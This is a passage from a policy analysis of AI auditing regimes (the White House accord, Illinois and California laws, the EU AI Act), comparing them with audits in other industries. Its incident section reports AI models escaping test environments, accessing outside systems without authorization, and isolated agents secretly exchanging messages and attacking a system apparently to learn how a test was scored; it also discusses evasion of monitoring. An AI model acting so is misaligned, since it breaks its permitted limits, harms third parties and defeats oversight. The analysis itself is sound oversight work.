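| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
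| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The White House statement, as reported, named no auditors, and none of the six companies appears to have announced one since. The reported dates did not include a deadline for a first audit.

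The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired that early could point out gaps in the draft standards. But Desai, the audit-firm executive quoted earlier, warns that a firm's objectivity is doubtful if it assesses controls it helped design. The accord has no rule against this, since it doesn't define independence.

According to the National Law Review, the accord also designates no federal agency to supervise compliance and gives the government no role in choosing or approving auditors. It makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that faults are fixed, but doesn't specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious one. The committee could delay a release or accept management's promise to fix the problem later.

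Another weakness is that the accord has auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. If a company's control is to give every new model an easy test of hacking ability, an auditor could find that the control is operating as intended because staff ran the test every time. The chemical industry's certification had the same weakness, because a company with modest goals could pass.

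### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier in September. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work within the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

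An embedded evaluator can see decisions as managers make them, while an annual auditor mostly has to reconstruct them from records. The nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants for a similar reason. But those inspectors work for an agency that can close the plant, and an evaluator who depends on the developer for access has no such backing. People who spend every day with a company's staff may also come to share the staff's view of which risks are acceptable.

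Neither the accord nor the December dates require embedding evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), published by Bloomberg, reported only that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had previously committed to having independent evaluators. It is unconfirmed whether either company has since admitted one, how much the evaluator may see, or whether the evaluator may publish criticism the company dislikes.

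Demis Hassabis's July proposal would move the testing outside the companies. AI developers would fund a standards body with government backing, and most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities, including deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, TechCentral reported. Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

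In its first stage, the body could do little to a company that withheld a model, so it would resemble the power grid's voluntary council before 2007. In the second stage, a developer that failed the tests could not sell its model in the largest AI market, which would be a greater penalty than any in the accord. Hassabis wanted the body to be working by the end of 2026, but developers were still discussing it in mid-September.

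### What an AI audit would have to check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its unreleased models. They identify four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, the model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, theft of data or weights, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Testing one released model covers only part of this risk, because a model used internally can also cause damage, and a thief may prefer to steal the newest model.

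These audits require two kinds of expertise. Suppose a company bars any release until its safety team has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks and approved it. An accounting firm can check that the team approved each release beforehand, interview staff about how they decided, and look for releases that bypassed the team, but it may not notice that the test was too easy. A technical evaluator can run a harder test, but may never learn that managers released a previous model despite a bad result. Desai also distinguishes assurance professionals from technical evaluators, and thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

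Even a skilled evaluator can miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to get around a restriction in one of every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000). A company that runs a million similar tasks should expect about 100 cases. The evaluator would therefore learn more from good records of how the model behaves in ordinary use than from a few more weeks of testing.

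Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The table's last column shows their view of feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models and anything the company hides | Already, with early pilots done |
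| 2 | Several months or more | Careless practices, selective reporting of test results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Faults outside the sample and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
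| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Level 3 would give auditors full access to models and training records, the right to examine any decision, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. Level 4 would add tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues consider Level 4 infeasible at present and compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty.

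They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 1, an auditor can query and test the model but takes most of the company's statements on trust. In some other industries, this would not be called an audit. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and checks that the model being examined is the one the company has deployed. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has completed a level 2 audit since January.

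A company could meet the accord's third commitment with a level 1 audit, because the accord doesn't set a level. It could not reach level 3 if it paid its own auditor, as companies usually do, because Brundage and colleagues require the money to come from elsewhere at that level. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the highest levels several million dollars a year. The six companies could easily afford any of these. They have more reason to worry about leaks, because auditors at the higher levels would see their training data and methods.

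The levels are a proposal. The researchers in Gujarat measured how many faults environmental audits found, but nobody has done this for the AI levels. Several of the 48 authors work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI, so they stand to gain if companies buy more audits. Still, the scale makes a favourable report easier to interpret. For example, if a level 1 audit finds "no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" after three weeks of testing, readers have little reason to believe that the company has no other model with that ability.

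### Pairing accountants with technical testers

The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC (the AI Underwriting Company) already combines the two kinds of work. According to Desai, its certification, AIUC-1, supplements a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

For a customer buying an AI agent, this is better than a SOC 2 report alone, which examines procedures and records but wouldn't normally test how the agent behaves. Quarterly tests still go out of date sooner than Desai's phrase "as risks evolve" might suggest. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. If a company updates its agent every two weeks, customers will use about six versions between tests, so they would need to know which changes trigger a new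 test before the quarter ends.

AIUC-1 covers agents, while the accord mainly concerns how developers control their most advanced models during training and use. A developer with a certified customer-service agent could still have weak controls over an unreleased model in its research department. The pairing is more useful to the accord as an example of how an accounting firm and a technical evaluator could share an assignment.

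### What a yearly review could have found

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had gone beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet from those environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization in four cases. It reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

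A yearly review could have found some of the conditions that made such incidents possible. If a company's rule is that test environments have no internet connection, an auditor can inspect the settings and try to connect. Accounting and security firms routinely do this kind of work. But these checks only work while the faulty environment exists. If a team uses an environment for four weeks and the auditor visits for one week at a random time of year, there is only about a 10% chance that the two overlap. An auditor who samples records from the whole year has a better chance of finding the fault, if the company kept records of each environment's settings.

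A review of controls is much less likely to catch a model that finds a new way out of an environment that staff set up correctly. To catch that, somebody would have to read the records of what the model did. The evaluation group METR, which investigated one of the incidents and reported in August, found that AI agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that their attack on an outside system seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The findings gave the developer and outsiders an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a fault to repair. However, METR, like the investigators who examined card processors after breaches, knew where to look because the incident had already happened.

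Outsiders can't be relied on to be the first to report a break-in by an AI model. Visa and MasterCard noticed the theft at Heartland through their own monitoring, and anyone can search the public logs of website certificates. But some of the organizations that AI models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. AI developers have no equivalent of the certificate logs, so detection depends largely on the developers' own records.

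Auditors could therefore usefully check how developers record and classify incidents. Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may be trivial, but a company has a reason to classify a serious one as minor if disclosure would be embarrassing. An auditor could draw a random sample of the minor incidents and classify them again without seeing the company's decisions. This would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat and wouldn't require the top assurance levels.

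### A body to oversee the auditors

The accord doesn't say who would check the quality of these auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until such a body exists, they want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public assessments of audit quality. They also want standard terms of engagement, to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies.

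Hassabis's proposed standards body would test models, while the one Brundage and colleagues propose would check the people who test them. One organization could do both, but somebody else would then need to check its tests.

Accreditation would also have to deal with a shortage of people who can do the audits. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Requiring long experience might exclude most technical evaluators and leave the market to accounting firms, but the accrediting body's approval would mean little if it accepted everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiers of accreditation and separate endorsements for specialities, which would let a small security laboratory qualify for the part of an audit it understands.

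If the government approved auditors, it could also reject a competent one for political reasons. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate AI, many of which have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. An oversight body with an independent board and published criteria would make political rejections harder, though a government can still replace such a body's leaders and cut its budget, as the PCAOB's recent history shows.

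### The argument over the accord

The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, describes the accord as "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation. The best argument for the accord is its speed. The AI companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas the power grid got mandatory standards 15 years after its trustees called for them. Congress might take years to pass an equivalent law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House lunch, has called for voluntary commitments instead.

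Supporters can also point out that developers know things about their models that regulators do not. The National Law Review notes that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. Because the accord doesn't restrict who may be an auditor, a company can hire the evaluators who best understand its models, including those the administration distrusts. Audit results could later help legislators write a better law, and the accord states that "it may make sense to codify" its measures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step.

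Critics object that nothing happens to a company that breaks its word. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government reviewer of foreign investments compares the accord with the security agreements that the reviewer's team negotiated. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories mostly wrote that they "believe" each company "should" take certain steps, and government lawyers would strike out both words because they make compliance impossible to test.

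This criticism applies less fully than it did in September. The accord's last lines commit each company to carrying out the controls and audits. The December dates are specific enough to test, since each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by 1 January 2027. But a company could meet that deadline by hiring a weak auditor for a narrow assignment, and the accord sets no penalty for missing it.

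The second objection is that the auditors may not be independent. The cybersecurity specialist Adjei, in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, points out that companies will appoint their own auditors and their own boards will review the findings. Desai argues that without standards for qualifications and conflicts of interest, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells such audits and would benefit from standards that favoured established audit firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, similarly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

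Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. In Gujarat, factories paid auditors much less than a proper audit would have cost, and many of the reports were false. AI companies have more money and get more public attention than the factories did, so they may be willing to pay for good work. But they also have more to lose from a critical report, and the accord lets them keep it private, so someone who hears that a developer "passed" couldn't tell whether the audit was thorough.

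The lack of penalties matters less for accidental faults. A developer that learns its test environments are connected to the internet will usually want to disconnect them, whether or not anyone can fine it, so an auditor hired under the accord could prevent real damage. The accord is least reliable when an auditor's finding would delay a valuable release. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", which overlooks the faults that companies would willingly fix, but supporters have not explained what would make a company accept a delay. A board committee might insist on it, and the FTC might act if the company misled the public. Unlike the Illinois and California laws on AI audits, the accord itself gives no outside body a role in deciding whether to delay a release.

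## AI developers: audits required or licensed by law

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American state law that requires AI developers to hire outside auditors. California and New York also regulate advanced AI, but the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither has an equivalent rule. In September California passed two laws that set conditions for AI auditors but don't oblige developers to hire them. In the European Union, officials can examine the models themselves.

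### Whom the Illinois act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The act requires audits of companies that train such models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trained an equally capable model would have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but would not need an auditor. The act sets no minimum level of activity in Illinois (DLA Piper, 2026), so it isn't clear that a developer could avoid it by keeping its offices elsewhere.

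Much of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the harm would result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

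The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Unlike a company that commissions a SOC 2 report, an Illinois developer can't leave its unreleased models out, so the auditor has a written promise about them to check.

### What the auditor examines

Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting at the beginning of 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after.

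The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and public statements, and must describe any material deviations. The act doesn't define either term. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 40 safety tests before each release, but runs only 38. The auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance if the two missing tests repeated others, but should not if they were the only tests of whether the model could help make a biological weapon. A lead auditor must sign the report, which must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

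The required audit leaves out developers' important duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. That duty is in a separate section of the act, and the auditor has to check compliance only with the section on frameworks. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so a careful auditor could still review how staff classify them. But an auditor could skip checking whether the company reported them to the state.

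Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by working with a technical evaluator. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for secrets that a foreign government might want to steal. They also make the audit harder to check, because an inspector who later reviews it may find little evidence in the file. The act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff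 or test a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and a developer could reply that the act grants access only to "materials".

### The developer's hold on the audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. A ban on pay that depends on the result stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the following year. The act doesn't limit how many years an auditor may serve, and no state agency approves auditors or repeats their work.

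The developer also writes the framework. The act lists the subjects the framework must cover but sets no minimum for most of them, so a company can choose how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply. The company may have a reason to promise less, because breaking its own framework violates the act but writing an undemanding one does not. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem.

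The state is entitled only to a redacted report. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may still redact the report if either office asks for it.

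The drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports anyway, because one clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests. The Attorney General could presumably seek one in a lawsuit. But the full report would be most useful before the Attorney General decides whether to sue, when the developer controls what the state sees.

### How supporters can answer

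The act's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the act. Their support may show that they consider audits useful, that the audits will cost them little, or that they want their competitors to bear the same cost.

The best argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody yet knows which tests the law should require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes Anthropic making this argument in 2024, when the company wanted government and industry to try out a testing system before settling its standards. A legislature that wrote detailed tests into a statute might have to amend it every year. Publication also gives outsiders some influence, because customers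 and journalists can see whether a developer has dropped a safeguard. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The risk of a leak is a weak reason to withhold technical details from two state offices that already receive confidential incident reports under the act. Supporters can defend the redactions as protection against leaks that would help a thief. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

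The act also lets the state learn about violations from employees, without relying on the auditor. They may know about a breach missing from the records the auditor samples. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the Attorney General, and the developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign contracts that prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

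It is harder to argue that the protections for the auditor's independence are sufficient. The report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them, which exposes unusual ties but doesn't address the ordinary conflict, which is that the client can switch auditors.

### Penalties smaller than the likely gain

The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can incur the penalty by failing to have an audit, publish a required document, report a critical incident or follow their own framework, or by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

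The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. In the earlier example, a company gains $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a product early. Even if Illinois were certain to catch the violation and impose the maximum, the company would be $49 million ahead. Twenty separate violations could cost up to $58 million, but the act doesn't specify whether one skipped test that affects 20 releases counts as one violation or 20.

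An audit could make a breach riskier for the developer in other ways. A report that describes a material deviation gives the Attorney General evidence. The act also preserves people's rights under other laws, so someone injured by a model could cite the published version of the report in an ordinary lawsuit. These risks give the developer more reason to want a lenient auditor.

The act doesn't give the state or the auditor the power to delay a release. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the civil penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The filing may be more useful for raising money, because each large developer must pay a share of the state's cost of administering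 the act.

### California's first plan: a certificate as a legal defence

California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits, but no bill with an AI audit requirement had become law by July 2026, according to the Assembly committee. One version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General, but the final law left out this requirement. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations as calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

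The first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Each organization would have written its own plan for auditing developers and certifying their products. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer whose product was certified when it injured someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

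Legislators then removed this protection in stages. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) is the source for the May 2025 version, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is the source for the final text.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
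| May 2025 | Department of Justice | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise |
| June 2026 | A state agency, under criteria from a new commission | No special protection |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Opponents of the first version included both the Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that a company with immunity has less reason to be careful and that injured people would bear losses they did not cause. It also pointed out that applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the designated bodies and estimated that only a handful would qualify.

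### Private regulators that compete for clients

The idea behind the bill's first version appeared earlier in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They propose that governments decide what results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. Every company in the market would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways to reach the required result. They also expect private regulators to attract technical staff that governments struggle to hire.

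Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that met a licensed private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The first version of SB 813 was closer to this plan than to Hadfield and Clark's, because joining was optional and brought a legal benefit.

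The obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose two bodies offer certificates with the same legal effect, but meeting their standards costs a developer $30 million at one and $5 million at the other. The developer will choose the second, and the stricter body must relax its standards or lose clients. The bodies will compete on quality only if someone other than the developer can tell a strict certificate from a weak one and cares about the difference.

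Both proposals address this by letting the government revoke a lenient regulator's licence, which would threaten the regulator's whole business. Under Ball's plan, the regulator's clients would also lose their legal protection, so they would have a reason to avoid a regulator that might lose its licence. SB 813's first version would similarly have let the Attorney General revoke a body's designation if the body systematically ignored its own plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods, or certified a product that then caused significant harm. Designations would also have expired after three years.

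Revoking a certifier's licence works as a penalty only if the government can tell when a certifier is too lenient, and waiting for accidents is a slow way to find out. If lax certification raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3% a year, a government that watches only for accidents has about a 74% chance of seeing none in ten years (0.97^10). It would learn much more by testing a sample of certified products itself. The threat of revocation is also less credible if few certifiers qualify. If one of three certifies half the industry, the government may hesitate to revoke its licence, as Visa hesitated to cut off Heartland.

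### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market fee, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year, the IVO must report on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

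No developer has to hire an IVO. Because the law dropped the legal defence, developers have less reason to look for a lenient IVO, but also less reason to hire one at all. Demand may come from customers and insurers. It may also come from the Illinois act, since a developer could choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, and the agency would still have to consider applications after that.

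BSA, a software trade association, objected that California was writing rules for independent verification organisations (IVOs) before establishing where IVOs were needed. It feared that the state would favour some methods too early and that customers would come to expect an IVO's approval even where another kind of check was better. This concern is reasonable in a young field. But if legislators wait until audits are common before setting conditions for auditors, companies will already have chosen their auditors with no such conditions in place.

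AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. A covered audit assesses controls needed for an AI system to comply with state law, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit that only checks a developer's promises under the White House accord would probably not meet this definition.

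Registered auditors may not audit controls they helped design, which the Illinois act doesn't expressly prohibit. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. Their reports must disclose what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone who hopes to work for the client later still has a reason to please it.

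An auditor can register without the state finding it competent. Applicants submit a description of their services, any certifications and their procedures, and the law doesn't require the agency to test them. The agency may investigate when somebody reports a violation, and may remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or object. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's.

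A licensed accounting firm that follows the AICPA's standards automatically meets most of the conduct and reporting rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates alleged violations by these firms. This saves firms from following two sets of similar rules. Their AI audits will also have much the same oversight as their SOC 2 reports, which no public body routinely inspects.

### Europe: officials who can test the model

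The European Union has given its officials powers that neither state has given its own. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

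The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

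Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A one-in-five chance of that fine is an expected loss of €60 million, more than the gain in the earlier example. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, as they have been for electric utilities. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has yet evaluated a model or fined a developer under these powers.

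Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter expects signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often while evaluators are scarce.

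The company selects these evaluators, so they have the same conflict of interest as under the Illinois act. But the Commission can examine the model afterwards. An evaluator who passes a dangerous model risks being contradicted by officials who test it later, much as an auditor in Gujarat risked a repeat measurement. The size of this risk depends on how often the Commission uses its power. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies with the EU AI Act in other ways.

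### Federal proposals and the threat to state laws

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would direct a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set rules on their conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year.

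The draft would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois act. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. It would have access to staff as well as unredacted records. The Center would receive the results and could refer cases to the US Attorney General. Developers would still choose among the licensed firms, so the Center would have to watch for lenient ones.

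Anthropic published its own proposal the same month, under which the outside evaluator, instead of the developer, would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's estimate of the risk. Anthropic also suggested that government or a pooled fund pay evaluators, so that their next contract would depend less on a favourable review. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research.

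The discussion draft has no legal force, and it is unconfirmed whether its sponsors have formally introduced it or any committee has voted on it. The states' laws face a more immediate risk that Congress or the courts will override them. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

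If Congress overrode state laws without requiring audits itself, the only American audit mandate for frontier developers could disappear before the first audit in 2028. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided that the federal rules on independent audits and incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent. A statute like the Obernolte–Trahan draft might qualify, but the White House accord would not because it doesn't require audits.

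## How membership enforcement and state enforcement compare

Some of the heaviest penalties in the cases so far had no statute behind them, and some statutes carry only light ones.

| Case | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Worst penalty | Do outsiders see the result? | Is there law behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants since 2005 | Trade association | Accredited audit firm | The company | Expulsion | Industry-wide figures | No |
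| Nuclear plants (INPO) | INPO | INPO staff and engineers on loan | The utilities together | A poor rating in front of other chief executives | No | Indirectly, through the NRC |
| Payment cards | Council owned by the card networks | Qualified assessor, or the merchant itself | The merchant | Loss of card payments | Only for service providers on public lists | In three states |
| Website certificates | Browser makers and the CA/Browser Forum | Accounting firm or accredited assessor | The certificate authority | Removal from browsers | Largely | No |
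| Power grid since 2007 | NERC, with FERC's approval | Regional bodies | Electricity customers, through compulsory charges | More than $1 million a day | Not for security violations since 2020 | Yes |
| Gujarat factories, reformed audits | The state | Assigned auditor, with repeat checks | Central pool | Closure | No | Yes |
| US public-company auditors | PCAOB | PCAOB inspectors | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | Permanent loss of registration | In part | Yes |
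| White House accord | Each developer | Auditor the developer hires | The developer | None | Not required | No |
| Illinois act | Each developer, on subjects the act lists | Auditor the developer hires | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Summary and redacted report | Yes |
| EU AI Act | EU law and a voluntary code | Evaluators the developer selects, and officials if they choose | The developer, except when officials test | 3% of turnover, or withdrawal from the market | In part | Yes |

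In six of the ten rows, the company being checked pays its own checker, both with and without a law. The penalties vary much more. A browser maker can end most of a certificate authority's business, while a large AI developer could easily afford an Illinois fine.

The routes differ mainly in whether they can reach companies that do not join, compel access, impose a penalty larger than the gain from a breach, and keep working when political or commercial interests change. No route can reliably do all four.

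### Companies that stay out

An association's rules bind only its members, and careless companies have the most reason not to join a strict association. The accord likewise covers only six companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord's controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

A business partner can enforce rules on any company that depends on it. Cloud providers are the nearest AI equivalent of the browser makers, since many developers rent computing power from them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that such providers keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. But Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no outside provider could cut them off. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can also run it on their own hardware.

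A state can bind every company in its jurisdiction that meets the law's threshold, but it would have trouble punishing a foreign developer that has no staff, assets or customers there.

### Access and candour

An audit firm working under the accord sees only what its client agrees to show it, while a government can require a company to disclose information. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents in its current investigation of several AI companies.

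Legislators do not always give the state the power to compel disclosure. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report, while a card network or browser maker can demand more by contract. Compulsion also works better for obtaining documents than frank opinions, which is why the nuclear regulator limited its own use of INPO's reports. A technician at an AI company might tell a trusted evaluator that a safety test was too easy, but say much less to an investigator preparing a case.

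### What the penalties are worth to an AI developer

In the earlier example, a developer gains $50 million by skipping a safety test and has a 0.3 chance of being detected and punished. The table applies the deterrence condition to five penalties. The values of the membership and the partner's business are assumptions.

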